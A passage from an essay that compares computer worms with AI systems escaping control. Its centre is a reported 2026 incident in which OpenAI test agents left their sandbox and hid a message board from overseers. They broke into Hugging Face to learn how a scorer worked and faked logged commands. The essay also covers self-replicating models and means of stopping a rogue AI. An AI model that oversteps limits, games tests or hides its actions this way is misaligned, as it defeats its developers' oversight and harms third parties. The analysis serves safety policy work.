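Political hostility did not rule out cooperation either. Nationalist hackers in China and Korea often attacked Japanese networks, yet in 2004 response teams from all three countries took part in a joint drill. Slayton and Clarke conclude that the network of response teams stayed partly regional because people built it through regional friendships and with regional money, not because the work required it. If they are right, the history shows that a worldwide body would be slow and difficult to build, but not that it would be impossible. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) argues that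 work on a similar network for AI agents should begin now, since the one for response teams took well over a decade.

By 2003 Spafford doubted that CERT was having much effect. It published warnings weeks or months after they had appeared on mailing lists, and it seemed to have played little part in the response to several recent worms. He thought many people working together did better than a single centre, which is a good argument against putting one body in charge of the response to a worm. But he also complained that nobody was collecting reports of even a majority of incidents, and a central body with the power to require reports could do that.

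### Four reasons to think control is not feasible

Governments make malware as well as suffer from it, which is a further problem for proposals to create a control body. Borghard and Lonergan (2018), in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, argue that traditional arms control can't work for such weapons because states can't measure one another's strength, predict the effects of new tools, verify compliance or easily punish cheating.

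**Malware is easy to copy and hide.** Inspectors can count warheads and watch a state destroy them, but a state that deletes a piece of malware can keep a copy or write it again on almost any computer. Borghard and Lonergan infer that inspectors would need access to all of a government's networks.

A body could avoid this problem by policing how states use malware, not what malware they own. Helene Pleil and colleagues suggest an approach of this kind in research covered by Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach*. The National Interest's *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* points out that nuclear monitoring also once looked hopeless. It became practical when scientists learned to detect nuclear tests from a distance and negotiators designed agreements around what the sensors could pick up. A worm that spreads widely is also easy to detect, and it leaves copies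 for investigators to study.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect because a test can warn other countries before anyone uses the weapon, whereas a worm is usually already doing harm by the time outsiders detect it. Malware built for quiet sabotage can also go unnoticed for years, as fast16 did. Policing the use of malware would work best against conspicuous worms like NotPetya, which also do the most harm to bystanders.

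**Defenders use the same tools as attackers.** Security companies use exploits to test whether their customers' computers are vulnerable, and Marcus Hutchins had to run WannaCry to find out what it did. A treaty banning the possession of malware would hamper the people who stop worms.

But a treaty can define a weapon by its purpose, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does so that industry can keep using toxic chemicals for peaceful ends. Defenders also have much less use for a finished worm than for an exploit. They may need to study a destructive worm on an isolated network, but they hardly ever have a reason to release one onto strangers' computers, so a ban on release would not restrict most defensive work.

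**Inspection would expose secrets.** Anyone who reads an exploit learns about the flaw it targets and can use that flaw or tell the software's maker, who will patch it. Inspection may therefore make an exploit useless, whereas a missile still works after an inspector has counted it. Borghard and Lonergan find it unthinkable that a state would give outsiders free access to its networks.

States also couldn't easily rely on their spies to check compliance. During the Cold War, satellites could photograph missile sites without entering them, but a spy usually has to break into a government's network to see inside it. A government that discovers the break-in can't tell whether the intruder is checking compliance or preparing an attack, so an attempt to verify the treaty could start the conflict the treaty was meant to prevent.

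This is a convincing argument against inspecting arsenals, but it barely applies to the other two powers. A government could report that its worm had escaped, or carry out an order to clean infected computers, without revealing its other tools. The report would reveal something about the worm, but outsiders would already have copies of it.

**The leading states want to keep their arsenals.** US intelligence estimated in 2017 that more than 30 states were developing programmes for attacking computers. In October 2015 Christopher Painter, the US State Department's cyber coordinator, said, "I don't think it makes sense to have a cyberarms treaty." He was denying reports that the United States was negotiating one with China, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *State Department Cyber Coordinator*.

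States sometimes accept limits if their rivals accept them too. In September 2015 the United States and China agreed not to steal companies' secrets by hacking. China-US Focus cited reports that this kind of spying declined over the following year, though the decline may have begun before the agreement. The agreement is weak evidence that states will give up tools they value, because the United States said it already did not spy for its companies' benefit.

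Governments might refuse a control body because they want to keep their arsenals. Unlike the other obstacles, this is not a reason to think such a body would fail if they agreed to one.

### What people have proposed

Calls for a treaty are older than the best-known worms of the 2010s. INSS's *A Cyber Warfare Convention?* describes an August 2010 speech by Richard Clarke, a former adviser to three US presidents, who wanted governments to think seriously about arms control for cyber weapons. The most ambitious plan came from Microsoft in February 2017, three months before WannaCry.

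In *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed a treaty to protect civilians from attacks by states in peacetime. Governments would promise not to attack private companies or critical infrastructure. They would also have to report flaws to software makers rather than stockpile, sell or exploit them. That rule would have required the NSA to tell Microsoft about the flaw behind EternalBlue years before the exploit leaked.

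Smith compared the organisation that would support the treaty to the IAEA, but it would have had much weaker powers. Experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society would have examined attacks and published evidence of which state was responsible. Unlike the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, the organisation would not have inspected arsenals before an attack.

Painter dismissed the plan within weeks, saying, "It misses the mark." He argued that it would limit America's options for building partnerships against attackers, according to Weber (2017), in *State Dept.'s top cyber official rejects call for 'Digital Geneva Convention'*. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) suggested that it might be harder to achieve than ending the deadlock in the UN's expert group. Hinck (2018), in *Private-Sector Initiatives for Cyber Norms*, reports that no state had officially endorsed it by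 June 2018. A companion pledge for industry won more support, with 34 technology companies promising in April 2018 not to help governments attack civilians, though Google, Amazon and Apple had not signed.

Microsoft also paid for the RAND study by Davis and colleagues, which recommended an attribution organisation with no government members. States often keep their evidence secret, they make accusations for political reasons, and they would steer investigators away from their own operations. The study proposed a group of 20 to 40 technical and legal experts from around the world, and named Microsoft, the Russian company Kaspersky and the Chinese company Huawei as possible members. The group would choose among cases submitted by victims, use evidence from the victims' networks, and publish its findings along with any dissent. It would leave punishment to others, whereas an earlier proposal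 from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, had considered giving such a body a role in enforcement.

This plan largely avoids the problem of secret arsenals because a victim would invite the investigators in. But a reader commenting on a summary of the plan by the Internet Governance Project (2017) called it naive to leave governments out, since they can compel testimony and only they can impose most penalties. Davis and colleagues accept that some cases can't be solved without government intelligence.

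An independent organisation could have checked the technical evidence that the hacking group Sandworm was behind NotPetya, and might have made it more credible in countries that distrust Western governments. But the organisation might not have been able to link Sandworm to Russian military intelligence.

No organisation of this kind has become an accepted judge of attacks by states. Stimson Center's *Attribution and Responsive Action* (2026) describes a 2026 workshop in Geneva where diplomats and researchers were still discussing how attribution could lead to accountability.

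Other proposals would put particular targets off limits. The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a group of former officials and other experts, wanted to protect the internet's core systems and election technology. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment proposed a ban on tampering with banks' data. Hinck found in 2018 that no state had officially endorsed any of these either. Later that year dozens of governments signed the Paris Call, a voluntary declaration that covers elections and the internet's core, but it created no enforcement body.

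Limits on targets work better against hackers who choose their victims than against worms. The proposed rule on banks, for example, covers only activity that "intentionally manipulates" their data, so it might not apply to a worm that reached a bank by chance. A limit on a type of weapon would suit worms better. States could ban the release of destructive worms that don't check their target, such as NotPetya. They could often judge compliance without entering anyone's networks.

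### Impossible or unwanted?

The two common explanations for the lack of a control body are that malware can't be controlled in this way and that powerful states don't want it to be. They are hard to separate because each can cause the other. A government that expects its rivals to cheat has a reason to keep its own weapons. Wanting to keep them also gives a government a reason to exaggerate how easy it is to cheat.

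*Why the World Needs an International Cyberwar Convention* reports that many governments prefer no binding rules and justify this by citing the difficulty of verification and the speed of technical change. It argues that other kinds of arms control have overcome similar obstacles. The history of biological weapons partly supports this. In 1972 governments agreed to ban them without creating an inspectorate, so a lack of verification doesn't always prevent a treaty. But the Soviet Union joined the ban and secretly kept a large weapons programme, and sceptics would predict similar violations of a malware treaty.

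Government records of private discussions could help show whether officials looked hard for ways to verify a treaty and failed, which would support the claim that control was impossible, or rejected the idea mainly to protect their own operations. The public record slightly favours the second explanation, since Painter's reported objection to Microsoft's plan was about America's freedom to act with its partners, not about verification, though this was one official's answer to a question at a conference.

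Two governments could also test the claim about inspection by hiding malware on a test network and seeing whether a joint team could find it without learning anything else of value. Repeated failure would be good evidence that inspectors could not do this, at least with current methods. If the team succeeded, governments would have a much weaker technical excuse for refusing inspections.

The simplest way to test whether states reject malware controls because arsenals are hard to inspect would be to offer them a treaty with no inspections and only an easy obligation, such as warning other governments when they learn that their own worm has escaped. Some would probably break the rule, but a state could accept it without opening its networks or giving up any exploits. If the leading states rejected even this treaty, the difficulty of inspection would be an unlikely explanation.

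The reason probably differs for each power an international body would need to control malware. Inspecting arsenals may well be unworkable, because examining malware destroys it or gives it away. Mandatory reporting looks feasible, and the main obstacle seems to be that states don't want to admit what they have built.

Both explanations account less well for why no international body can order a response. Governments could have accepted Sekoia's offer to remove PlugX without revealing secrets or giving up weapons, yet most did not. Some may have lacked the staff or legal authority, and others may not have thought it worth the effort. Even if the major powers stopped objecting, a control body would also need these governments' consent.

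## AI systems that have acted outside their developers' control

People use the phrase "AI worm" for several problems. Somebody can use AI to write an ordinary worm, or build a worm that relies on an AI model to work out its own attacks. In both cases, a person decides to release it. An AI system can also break into computers against its developer's wishes, whether or not it copies itself. The best-documented case of this is from July 2026, when AI agents being tested by OpenAI broke into another company's systems.

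### People using AI to make worms

Few people can make a worm like NotPetya, because few can develop an exploit as powerful as EternalBlue. Halstead and Righetti call such exploits "elite", and they set out to estimate how much more damage worms would do if AI let many more people develop elite exploits.

Between July 2025 and January 2026, cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong records answered a survey on the risk from destructive worms, with 17 to 21 people in each wave. They estimated the risk if AI stopped improving, and the risk if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. By default, they were to assume that anyone could download the AI models and that the models had no safeguards.

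In the second scenario, the median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The median estimate of the year's total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Halstead and Righetti also built a model from attackers' abilities, their willingness to attack and the likely damage. It gave a smaller increase, of about $1 billion to $10 billion a year, but included only the first major worm.

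The sample is small, and the respondents had read a draft of the study before answering, so their agreement with it is not independent support. The median respondent thought that keeping the models on a company's own servers with safeguards, or giving defenders a four-month head start, would reduce the risk, but estimates of how much varied widely.

The survey's forecasts of AI progress already look too slow. The median expert expected AI to give hackers this much help in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. When they answered, the best models were good at finding vulnerabilities but weak at turning them into exploits. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos proved much better at developing exploits. Halstead and Righetti think the survey's threshold has not been met, because nobody has publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. But they find it hard to rule out that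 such a version would meet it.

AI help of this kind would change who can release a worm, but not how the worm behaves after release, since it would still follow fixed code. Individual hackers regularly released large worms between 1998 and 2005, before better security left most major attacks to states. If AI lets individuals release large worms again, more worms may come from people who, like Morris, test their programs poorly or not at all.

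### Worms that use an AI model

In June 2026 Guan and colleagues at the University of Toronto described an experimental worm that used an AI model. They ran the worm on a test network for seven days. Sceptics objected that the network was easier to attack than real ones. In the growth equation used for Code Red, an easier network raises both the number of machines a worm can infect and the rate at which each copy finds them, so an estimate of speed from a test network cannot be scaled up to the internet.

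The same month, Fortune (2026) quoted a security specialist, McGraw, who called a new AI-powered worm a wake-up call for the industry, as the Morris worm had been. McGraw said that older worms each relied on one flaw, while an AI worm can try any flaw it finds. This overstates the difference, because the Morris worm had four ways into a machine and NotPetya used stolen passwords as well as EternalBlue. But their makers chose those methods in advance, so defenders could take a copy apart and learn how to block it. A patch would close only one of an AI worm's possible routes. The maker of an AI worm would also have less control over its reach than Morris had, because nobody could list beforehand which machines it could enter.

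Whether anyone could recall the worm would depend on where its AI model runs. If each copy sends its questions to a model on a company's servers, the company can cut the worm off, so someone other than the worm's maker has a kill switch. If each copy carries the model weights with it, no company can do that, but the weights are large, so the worm can run only on machines powerful enough to use them.

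Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, has tested whether models can copy themselves to other computers. TokenFeed reports that the models' success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent in a year. In one test, an agent broke into a remote computer, copied its weights there and started a working copy, which then did the same. This left copies on computers in the United States, Canada, Finland and India, and each move took about 50 minutes. The agent used Qwen 3.6, a model with 27 billion parameters that anyone can download. Its weights take up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

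If every copy made another every 50 minutes, one copy would become 6,000 in about ten and a half hours, compared with 7.7 hours at Code Red's pace. That is a best case for the worm, since it assumes each copy can always find a vulnerable machine with enough computing power. The machines in the experiment were test targets. The results are good evidence that a freely available model can copy itself, but they don't show how many computers on the internet it could reach, or whether a model would try this without being asked.

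### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company had recorded more than 17,000 actions by the intruder but found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. It did not know whose AI was responsible, and it reported the intrusion to the police.

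OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity in its research systems. While investigating, its staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that some matched those its intruder had taken. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible.

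The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit vulnerabilities. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and ran the test in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents left that environment on 8 July and were inside parts of Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they ran their own commands on 41 servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private collections of code. They also obtained passwords and keys for several of Hugging Face's internal services, along with a limited amount of private data.

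Most of the evidence about the agents' behaviour comes from an outside investigation. OpenAI gave three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, access to the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their work, which include the models' written reasoning. The resulting paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents found a way to message one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now a public product.

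Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI has not published the exact wording of their instructions, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), but Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions clearly told each agent to use only one specified vulnerability in a target program. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way, and 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

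OpenAI (2026) first explained the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answer to any task. But the agents believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got their answers, and they lacked a way to make the answers look honestly earned. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer in OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

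Many agents wrote that what they were doing was outside the task or unethical, and did it anyway. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop others from moving private data. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, investigators found only three to six agents that briefly considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

### The signs that OpenAI had seen

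Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* picks out several earlier moments at which OpenAI could have stepped in.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using an improvised message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | Its significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
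| 27 June | A security alert, which staff traced to agents taking ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had caused an outage and had gained administrator access to an internal service | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual use of internal credentials | Began stopping the tests that day and linked them to Hugging Face the next |

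OpenAI's repair in early July was much like removing a worm from a machine without closing every way in. The company blocked the flaw it had found and wiped the message board in the process. Two days later, agents rebuilt the board by a different method, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

The repair deleted the messages but could not remove what the research model had already learned. The model was being trained while agents were using the first message board, and OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication between agents became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model. Some agents had also earned higher scores by breaking out of the limits of their tasks, which made later versions more likely to do the same.

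OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that some of these signs should have led to an earlier response. The company had systems that checked models' reasoning for misbehaviour, but it did not run them on this test. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. The claim concerns records of a known incident, and OpenAI had tuned the system to recognise the behaviour in them, so it is weaker evidence of how the system would handle something new.

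### Did any agent copy its own weights?

If an agent had copied its weights to an outside computer and started running there, the incident would have been much more like a worm, and OpenAI could not have ended it by shutting down its own machines. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents taking credentials, code and datasets. It neither reports nor rules out that any of them took model weights.

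The outside investigation doesn't settle whether agents copied their weights. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to leave out the extent of the break-in, and they examined events only up to 13 July, before agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Platformer, argues that the public evidence is consistent with agents having copied their weights after 12 July. He doubts that they did, because he thinks the consequences would be obvious by now. The blog post *…but have the weights left the server?* also considers it unlikely, but argues that OpenAI should have to show that it didn't happen.

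Patel's reason for doubt is not very strong, because a copy could run unnoticed for some time. Two other reasons are stronger. Escaping from the computers that carried out the model's commands would not by itself have given an agent the model's weights. The agents were also trying to pass a test, and a copy of the model on someone else's computer would not have helped with that. On the other hand, if OpenAI has checked and found that no weights got out, it has every reason to say so and could easily do so.

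The model therefore probably stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout, but this has not been established. If so, the agents were more like hackers working remotely than like a worm, because they sent commands to Hugging Face's machines and left small programs there to run more commands, but did not leave copies of themselves.

### The four powers in July 2026

OpenAI unknowingly kept most of its control over the rate of the attack, because it decided how many agents to start. More agents joined the message board when OpenAI launched further tests on 10 and 11 July, and the attack weakened on 12 July because many runs had ended. No agent is known to have started another copy of the model outside OpenAI.

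Participation in the attack spread among the agents without OpenAI's approval. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. An agent that read the board could pick up the group's methods and aims, much as a computer picks up a worm. But the attack could spread only to agents that OpenAI launched, whereas Code Red could spread to any unpatched server on the internet.

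OpenAI lost control more completely over which systems its agents could reach. The agents crossed the boundary it had set around the test. Besides reaching Hugging Face, they used accounts on four other services and went deep into OpenAI's own network. According to Sanger, Stuxnet also crossed a boundary its makers had set, but because of an error in its prewritten code. OpenAI's agents searched for weaknesses in the boundary and found several that nobody had known about.

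The harm was small compared with what the agents could have done with their access, because they were looking for information about a test and people at Hugging Face detected them and shut them out. No safeguard like the check in Stuxnet's payload limited the harm. OpenAI could have had more control over the agents' effects, but it had deliberately left out the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT so that it could measure what the model was capable of. When it later repeated the test with them included, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

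OpenAI could have stopped the agents on any day in July, since they needed its computers to run. It began to do so about eleven days after they first reached the internet. On 19 July, it stopped the first runs five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys and took full control of a machine in OpenAI's cloud.

Although the agents ran entirely on their developer's machines, shutting them down took longer than one might expect. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with that family of research models, but on 29 July it shut down one more version that it had missed. Stopping the agents also did not undo their changes. On 19 July a different model found a key that earlier agents had stolen and left in storage, and used it to regain administrator access. Staff had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

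The incident seems to count as a loss of control up to 19 July, if the term covers a developer that can't in practice stop a system promptly. OpenAI always had the means to stop its agents, but for most of the time it did not know that it needed to. OpenAI is more cautious, calling the incident a "warning shot" and describing loss of control as something that today's models make possible.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, is much more pessimistic. In a personal essay that Platformer quotes, she writes that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", starting with the AI company itself. She thinks that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside such a company. She is partly concerned about agents hiding what they do. In about 7 percent of the records that the investigators examined, agents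 had faked commands so that the record showed one command while the computer ran another.

The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests that the agents meant to deceive the automated scorer, not people. But the same method could also mislead human investigators. Researchers traced Stuxnet's spread through the accurate logs it kept, which they could not do with a system that falsifies its records. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of the material. They saw no sign that it lied to them but could not rule it out.

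### Is it another Morris worm?

On 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, former NSA cybersecurity director Rob Joyce called the Hugging Face breach a "watershed moment". Nextgov's *Hugging Face AI breach is 'most consequential hack' since Morris Worm* (2026) reports that he found nothing comparable since 1988. The comparison makes more sense as a claim about how much people will have to change in response than as a claim about damage. The Morris worm disabled machines across the internet and NotPetya cost about $10 billion, while Hugging Face lost some private data and had to rebuild some of its systems.

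The Foundation for American Innovation describes both the Morris worm and the agents' messages as "normal accidents", a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that complex technologies will produce accidents however well people manage them. On this view, the Morris worm was a lesson that did little harm. It was a domestic accident, people could examine the culprit's motives, and it led to better preparation for hostile attacks. The agents' messages offer a similar chance to learn before somebody deliberately builds a group of agents for the same purpose.

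Perrow's idea of a normal accident, one that good management would not have prevented, fits the flaws that nobody knew about but fits the rest of the incident less well. OpenAI's staff had noticed the agents' behaviour three times before the attack and carried on with the tests, so better management might well have prevented it.

Morris deliberately sent a program into other people's computers and misjudged what it would do there, whereas OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside a test. The runaway worm at Xerox may be the closer precedent, since it was also an experiment run on its makers' own machines, though it never left the company's network.

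Since July, Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models broke into real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that another group of OpenAI agents had run their own message board on a German wiki.

OpenAI's main safeguard against a repeat is to read its models' reasoning more widely and act on what it finds within 30 minutes. Reading the reasoning worked well on the July records because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. Fortune reports that the reasoning of Astra, the model OpenAI was then introducing, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's did.

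## The argument from worms to uncontrolled AI, premise by premise

The argument from worms to AI is that worms escaped their creators' control and AI systems resemble worms, so AI systems will probably escape control too. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Analogy* classes this kind of argument as inductive reasoning, so its conclusion can be false even if its premises are true.

The most important resemblances are those that affect the outcome. The Morris worm and the Hugging Face break-in both began in the United States, but the country had no obvious part in either loss of control. Morris's lack of any way to send his worm commands, however, did help it escape. In *A causal approach to analogy*, Pietsch ties the soundness of arguments from analogy to causes. By that standard, worms are a good guide to AI if AI systems share the features that made worms hard to control and have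 no other feature that would prevent the same result.

An analogy can also be useful without proving anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* distinguishes its use as a source of ideas from its use as a justification. Worms easily meet the lower standard, since they suggest questions such as who could stop an escaped program. But someone who wants governments to act on AI because of what happened with worms has to meet the higher one. The full argument runs roughly as follows:

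1. Worms escaped their makers' control through ordinary error and recklessness.
2. AI systems share the features that made this possible.
3. The methods that stopped worms would work less well on AI.
4. The international response to worms was weak.
5. So governments should make international arrangements for AI before a serious loss of control.

### Error and recklessness

Of the three best-known cases, only the Morris worm was clearly an accident. Stuxnet's makers probably accepted some spread to get it into Natanz, and NotPetya's makers probably did not care about foreign victims.

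The premise still holds in a weaker form. Morris, the makers of Stuxnet and the makers of NotPetya all built some limit into their worms, but all still seem to have misjudged what would happen, because they were releasing programs into networks they did not own and could not fully test in advance. That cause doesn't depend on whether the maker was careless, reckless or unlucky, and it could easily apply to AI.

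However, these cases can't show how often makers lose control. People remember these worms because they escaped control, whereas a worm that did exactly what its makers wanted may never have been discovered. Fast16, the sabotage program from 2005, went unexplained for about two decades. Shoch and Hupp's worms ran without fault once the two had fixed the early problems. The history is good evidence that competent people can lose control of a self-spreading program, but it gives no failure rate to apply to AI companies.

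Worms released recklessly are also a weaker precedent for AI than worms that escaped through error. Whoever released NotPetya may have gained from it while strangers suffered most of the damage. OpenAI gained nothing when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it had to stop its tests, help the victim and explain the incident publicly. A company may still take risks to finish testing before its rivals, but it has much more reason than a hostile intelligence agency to avoid this kind of accident.

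### What AI systems share with worms

Worms were hard to control because they acted without an operator, ran on machines their makers did not own, and made more copies than anyone could find. AI agents clearly have the first feature. They have the other two only if a model can move to outside computers and run there, which many people doubt because models are so large.

The time needed to copy a model is

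t = 8S/R

where S is the size of its weights in bytes and R is the speed of the connection in bits per second. Weights of 500 gigabytes take 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes, at 1 gigabit per second. A one-megabyte worm takes eight thousandths of a second.

An hour per copy is slow for a worm but still fast enough to be worrying. If every copy made another every 67 minutes, one would become 6,000 in about 14 hours, roughly twice as long as at Code Red's pace. Hardware is a bigger obstacle. A 500-gigabyte model needs at least seven 80-gigabyte chips, plus some working memory. Six thousand copies would need more than 42,000 such chips, all in machines that the model could break into.

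Palisade Research's experiments with self-copying models support this. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, report that a model with about 119 gigabytes of weights needed 30 to 60 minutes to make each copy. At 1 gigabit per second, the transfer alone would take 16 minutes. They expect the main difficulty outside a laboratory to be finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable chips. Such servers are still a small share of those on the internet. The most capable models would also first have to get their weights out of their developers' systems, and might then need specialised equipment.

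In the growth equation used for Code Red, a model's large size matters mainly because it lowers N, the number of machines the program can infect. For Code Red, N was about 360,000. Nobody has published a comparable figure for a leading AI model, but it is presumably far smaller. It is likely to grow as capable models shrink and more companies install the chips needed to run them.

Some designs need fewer powerful machines. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the University of Toronto's experimental worm on an isolated network. Infected machines without strong chips sent their queries to infected machines that had them, which lets a few powerful computers direct attacks through many weak ones. This design also gives defenders a smaller set of machines to look for.

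A large file is also easier to guard. If a company limited the traffic leaving the servers that hold its 500-gigabyte model to 1 megabit per second, a copy of the model would take about 46 days to get out, while a one-megabyte worm would take eight seconds. Such a limit can't help once somebody has published the weights, and an agent that gained control of the equipment enforcing the limit could remove it.

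The usual reply to the objection about size is that an agent can do harm elsewhere without moving its weights. The Hugging Face incident shows this, since the agents took over machines there while the model probably stayed on OpenAI's computers. But the reply weakens another part of the argument, because a developer can switch off a model that runs on the developer's own computers. Worms were hard to stop because their copies ran on strangers' machines.

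An AI system that moves between machines could be as persistent as a worm, but only where it finds hardware that can run it. A system that stays put can attack any machine it can reach, but its developer can stop it after noticing the attack. Nobody has yet observed a leading model with both the reach of OpenAI's agents and the persistence of PlugX. The closest thing in July 2026 was that stolen keys and administrator accounts outlasted OpenAI's agents. AI systems therefore share enough with worms to cause unintended harm, but the evidence that they would be as hard to recall is much weaker.

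### Whether the old remedies would work on AI

Defenders who study one copy of a worm can learn to block every copy, but an AI system can change its methods, as OpenAI's agents did when they rebuilt their message board.

A simple model shows why this matters for patching. Suppose an attacker knows k ways into a type of machine, and owners have closed each of them on a fraction p of the machines, independently of the others. The share of machines with at least one way in is

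1 − pᵏ

If 90 percent of machines are patched against any given method of attack, an attacker with one method can enter 10 percent of them. With five methods the share is 41 percent, and with ten it is 65 percent. The last two figures are too high because owners who install one patch usually install others, so the same machines tend to stay open. Still, a rate of patching that would stop an ordinary worm could leave many targets for an AI system that has many methods.

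Defenders have AI too, and OpenAI credits Hugging Face's staff and their own AI agents with detecting and stopping the July intrusion. But the defenders could not get help from the strongest models. *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026) reports that Hugging Face tried models from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose safeguards blocked the work because it involved feeding them real attack code. The company then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own hardware. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to a programme for trusted defenders.

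Companies could avoid that problem by approving defenders before an attack. It is less clear whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall. AI can find flaws for software makers to fix, but an attacker needs only one flaw that a machine's owner has not patched. Open models help both sides, since the kind of model Hugging Face used for its defence could also run inside a worm.

A better objection is that developers can turn off hardware they own. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the research model behind most of the attack, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access. No maker of a major worm could do the same. A shutdown works only if the developer notices the problem, decides to act and holds every running copy. In July, OpenAI took about eleven days to notice. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues,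 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found no clear threshold in companies' safety policies for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response.

### If nobody can turn it off

Another study for RAND, Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), considers a much worse case, in which an AI system has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens a catastrophe. It examines three things the United States might be able to do quickly and without other countries' help.

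**Nuclear explosions in space** would create electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. A strong pulse would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, so reaching a tenth of the Earth's land would take around 150 explosions. Buildings weaken the pulse, and data centres may be especially well shielded. The explosions could also wreck the power grids that people would need for their response, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

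**Shutting down the internet.** The United States might find it easiest to attack the Domain Name System, which turns website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are based there. But the effects would take about a day to spread because many networks keep their own copies of these records. An AI system could also use numerical addresses directly. Disconnecting the physical network would be even harder, because it has more than 1,500 exchange points and 600 existing or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but would not cut every route.

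A shutdown would also slow the AI system without removing it, and people would have to organise the removal without the internet. A similar problem arose on a smaller scale with the Morris worm, when sites that had disconnected to protect themselves could not receive the fixes.

Another option is to release other AI systems against the rogue one. One kind would copy itself widely and use up the computing power that the rogue system needed. Another would find and delete the rogue system. Vermeer considers these tools more promising than the other options, but highly speculative.

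Programs released to hunt a rogue AI would also be worms, with the same problems of control. A kill switch would let people stop such a program after the crisis, but the rogue system might find the switch and use it first. Morris weakened his worm's check on its own numbers because he had a similar worry that opponents would exploit it. Stricter human control might also make a hunting program too weak to win, although it could use whole data centres while its opponent had to steal computing power.

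Vermeer concludes that none of the existing tools is likely to be reliable, that governments need to coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing this situation is extremely important. This is good support for the premise that old remedies would work badly against a highly capable system that had already spread everywhere. It is much weaker evidence about smaller escapes, because Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as isolating a network or cutting power to a data centre, which responders would presumably try first. Many of Vermeer's doubts also depend on how capable the system is. A shutdown would work better, for example, if the system could not find its way around a damaged internet.

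### How much the weak international response mattered

Governments were slow to assign blame for worms and to clean up after them, but informal groups contained most outbreaks on their own. This weak official response is a reason to worry about AI only if informal cooperation would fail to contain uncontrolled AI.

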